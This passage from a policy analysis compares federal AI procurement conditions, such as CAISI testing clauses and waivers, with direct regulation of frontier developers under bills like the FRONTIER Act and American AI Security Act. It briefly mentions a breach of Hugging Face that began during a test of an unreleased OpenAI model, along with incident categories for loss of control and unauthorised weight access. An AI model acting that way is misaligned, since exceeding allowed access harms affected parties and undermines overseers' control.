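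The evidence for notifying Congress is weaker. Section 889 required notice for waivers by agency heads, but the best-known waiver came from the Director of National Intelligence, and nothing shows that notice kept either kind rare. Notification takes little effort, though, and committees can at least ask questions about purchases that are too secret to publish.

Cure plans, which let a supplier fix a failure after award, need a deadline with a consequence. Under CMMC, a contractor that misses the 180-day deadline loses its conditional status and may face termination, according to Taft's *DoD Issues the Final Rule for the CMMC Program*. The Pentagon suspended outside certification before this deadline could be widely tested. The AI practices offer modest evidence that consequences work, since the threat of having to stop using a system led the Labor Department to pause or end some uses. The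 Department of Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses out of deployment, though this also exempted those uses from the practices.

A waiver for the CAISI condition could combine these features:

> The head of an agency may waive this condition for one purchase, for up to 180 days, if no eligible model can meet an urgent need. The Secretary of Commerce must agree in writing. Within 30 days of the waiver, the agency shall send its reasons to Congress and publish them, except for classified details, and the developer shall give CAISI access to the model. The agency may renew a waiver once.

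Under the fourth sentence, a waiver would only delay testing, because CAISI would still test the model soon after the agency started using it. The Secretary of Commerce is outside most buying agencies but answers to the same President, so the Secretary's signature would do little to prevent a waiver the White House wanted. When Commerce is the buyer, another official should sign.

The clause would also fail if agencies could decide which models it covers, because an agency could skip the procedure by giving a model a different label. CAISI or Congress should set the definition, with a public list of covered models, and pilots should count as purchases.

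## Procurement conditions compared with direct regulation

Many of the gaps in a contract condition, such as free trials, resellers and waivers, exist because the condition depends on a purchase. Congress could instead regulate frontier developers directly, and several bills would do so. A developer would then have the same duties whether or not it sold anything to an agency.

### The case for using contracts

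The argument for contract conditions rests on four premises. Agencies can impose them with little or no new law, they can do so quickly, suppliers want federal business enough to accept them, and voluntary federal schemes have become requirements before. If all four are true, the government could have safety duties in force while Congress was still debating a bill.

The first premise is mostly right for a testing condition but doubtful for a company-wide duty to follow a safety framework. The testing condition, which is the easiest to impose, therefore does nothing directly about models that developers keep internal.

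The premise that procurement is faster than legislation holds up better. The FAR Council turned the March 2026 DEI order into a contract clause in three weeks. GSA took about seven months, including a public comment period, to turn its March draft into a mandatory AI clause. The FRONTIER Act, the most developed of the bills, would give developers a year after enactment to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. If it became law in January 2027, those duties would start in January 2028. But an administration can also remove a contract condition within weeks.

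Tillipman cites FedRAMP and CMMC as evidence that voluntary schemes harden into requirements. She uses Section 508 as a model for a different route, in which Congress sets a purchasing standard by statute. Section 508 is evidence that purchasing rules can change a whole market, but not that agencies can do this without Congress. The standard spread partly because vendors had to document that their products were accessible, and other public bodies and large companies began asking for the same documents. A record of CAISI testing could spread the same way, but only if buyers could see it.

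FedRAMP is a closer precedent for a testing condition because it began as guidance. Agencies had their own reasons to keep it, since the cloud services held their data and one central review saved each agency from repeating the work. Tests for biological weapons risk mostly protect the public, so agencies have less reason to defend them. Tillipman also argues that federal risk frameworks outlast the administrations that create them, but the software security attestation did not, and the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside assessments before they became compulsory. The record is too mixed to predict that a testing condition would last.

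Another objection is that outsiders can't easily see what terms agencies have agreed to. Tillipman notes that the companies that fought the June 2026 order could oppose visible regulation, but would find it harder to fight terms scattered across thousands of solicitations. Scattering the terms makes them easier to adopt, but also harder for researchers and smaller bidders to check.

Agencies would also judge companies whose products they want. Officials kept negotiating for Anthropic's models while the government was excluding the company, and they would face similar pressure to overlook a safety failure by the maker of the best model. A regulator with no contract to protect would be more independent, although it might still answer to the same President.

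### What a federal contract is worth to a developer

Whether suppliers want the business depends partly on how much it is worth. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four frontier developers had a ceiling of $200 million each. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion that year, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026).

$200 million ÷ $20 billion = 1%

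Even 1% is probably too high, because the ceiling is the most the Pentagon could spend and OpenAI's revenue has grown since. In August 2026, The Business Times reported annualized revenue above $40 billion, which puts the ceiling at less than 0.5% of revenue, or about two days' worth.

At that rate OpenAI earns about $3.3 billion a month. If a contract condition delayed a launch by 30 days and the delay cost more than 6% of that month's revenue, OpenAI would save money by giving up the $200 million contract. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a contract of that size would equal 40% of revenue. Contract conditions therefore put the most financial pressure on smaller developers.

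The government's leverage could be greater than these figures suggest for several reasons:

- **Reputation.** Tillipman expects a record of government testing to carry weight with federal buyers even where no solicitation requires it. Banks and hospitals might start asking for it too.
- **Access.** The June order tells CISA to help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Developers that take part would also help choose which trusted partners get a model early.
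- **Clearances.** Work on classified networks needs approvals that a developer can't buy elsewhere, and it can lead to further defense business.
- **Fear of exclusion.** Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, so the company stood to lose far more than its own Pentagon contract.

The last source of leverage is legally risky, since Judge Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. It also failed to make the company drop its limits on military use, and Anthropic went to court instead.

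Tillipman observes that contractors in general lobby and litigate over terms but rarely give up government business. That is probably true of an access condition, but OpenAI's figures make it much more doubtful for a condition that models pass a test.

### The case for regulating developers directly

Supporters of regulation argue that a statute would cover every developer, give companies a right to appeal, and last longer than a contract term. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, is a good test of these claims. It bases a developer's duties on its size, counting affiliates and the previous 36 months.

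| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each model it deploys; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; get an independent audit every year |
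| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Have a licensed private verifier assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

A laboratory with almost nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, would probably fall below the bill's $50 million revenue threshold, however much it spent on training. It would then avoid the framework and audit duties, much as it would avoid a contract condition. Biological design models trained with less computing power would fall outside the bill completely.

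Within those limits, it would cover much that contracts do not. Its framework duty applies to every frontier model a large developer has, including those used only internally. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes any unauthorised access to model weights and any loss of control, whereas the state laws require that someone be hurt.

The appeal rights are also much stronger than anything in the June order. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90 days, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

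The bill's protections are less certain to last. Only Congress could repeal the statute, but a Secretary who disliked it could decline to issue emergency orders. Other parts would be harder to ignore, because state attorneys general who opted in could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting 200 days could cost as much as the full $200 million Pentagon ceiling. A contract condition has no comparable outside enforcer except whistleblowers, and the government can have their suits dismissed.

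### Slow passage, fixed tests and state rules

The most serious objection to regulation is that Congress may not pass it. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two members split it up. The House Science Committee approved the parts assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

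The safety provisions moved even more slowly. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revised version without releasing its text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill will expire in January unless Congress passes it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

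Congress could also write a poor test into law. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu introduced in July, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents. But it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would probably miss OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which began during a test of an unreleased model, even though Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. An agency could fix a similar flaw in a contract clause in its next solicitation, while Congress would have to pass an amendment.

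The FRONTIER Act has a smaller version of this problem. It would let officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to them.

Procurement is more flexible than direct regulation about testing methods. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that a bill to license competing verifiers would avoid fixing one method in law, because it would create several verifiers and let the government revoke their licenses. This is a fair answer, but a verifier would be immune from nearly all lawsuits if a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, so the threat of losing its license would have to keep it careful.

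Federal regulation might also displace stronger state rules. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI", as quoted in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's revision would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does.

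Even the original version would preserve states' purchasing rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). California could lose its frontier safety law and still refuse to buy untested models.

### The current alternatives

The American AI Security Act is closer to a testing condition. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again before deploying a substantially modified version, MeriTalk reports. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check each model for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

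Under the bill, a developer could generally deploy its model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill therefore combines the power to block a release, as in Anthropic's plan, with the time limit in OpenAI's. Like OpenAI's plan, it has the weakness that an administration could let every review lapse.

The White House accord of 29 September could take effect without Congress, but it places no new legal requirement on its six signatories. Agencies could give its promises legal weight by writing them into contracts. A company that promised an outside audit in the accord could skip it without legal penalty, but if a contract required the audit and the company falsely certified to the agency that it had taken place, the company could face a fraud claim.

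Only states have so far enacted broad safety duties for frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over the Illinois law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), and OpenAI's Chris Lehane has described aligned state laws as a way to set a national standard before Congress acts. Companies may find it easier to accept rules they helped write, but helping to write them also gives companies a chance to keep the rules mild.

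| Option | Who must comply | Main requirement | If the developer does not comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract condition on CAISI access | Developers whose models agencies buy | Access before release | Loses federal sales | Proposed |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered models | NSA review and, generally, its recommendations | Cannot lawfully deploy the model | In House committees |
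| Great American AI Act draft | Mainly large frontier developers, for its safety rules | Frameworks, audits and incident reports | Depends on the final text | Split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Frontier developers, by size | Frameworks, audits, verifiers and incident reports | Fines; emergency orders for imminent risks | In House committees; Trahan is revising it |
| White House accord | Six signatories | External auditor or evaluator | No new legal penalty | Signed |
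| Illinois audit law | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit | State fines | Law; audits start in 2028 |

### Contracts as a trial run or a supplement

The two routes can also work together. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a contract condition first and a statute afterward. Its later list of terms for a federal law leaves contracts out, which suggests that it sees contract conditions as temporary. Brundage and colleagues also want purchasing rules but don't expect them to be enough on their own.

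Trying the requirements in federal contracts first could answer practical questions before Congress settles the details. The American AI Security Act would set the review period at 30 days, though nobody has shown publicly that testers can finish in that time. After a year of contract conditions, officials would know how long tests took, how often developers disputed what counted as a new version, and how many models needed a second test. They would learn much less about uncooperative developers, since most companies in the trial would already work with CAISI.

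A trial can also delay a law. Tillipman observes that agreeing to a voluntary scheme gives companies their best argument against a mandatory one, and they could use a mild contract condition the same way. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a date for agencies to publish the trial's results.

Contract conditions could add consequences for developers even after a law passed. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, an agency could choose to buy only from very large developers whose verifier had found their safeguards adequate. The agency would not have to judge the safeguards itself, and a developer with a poor assessment would lose sales even if the risk was not imminent enough for an emergency order.

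Such a condition would have to comply with the bill's limits on federal power. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through emergency orders. An agency's decision not to buy a model would probably not count as restricting it, but a contract clause that barred the developer from releasing the model to anyone might. Congress could settle the question by stating that the bill does not limit agencies' choice of what to buy.
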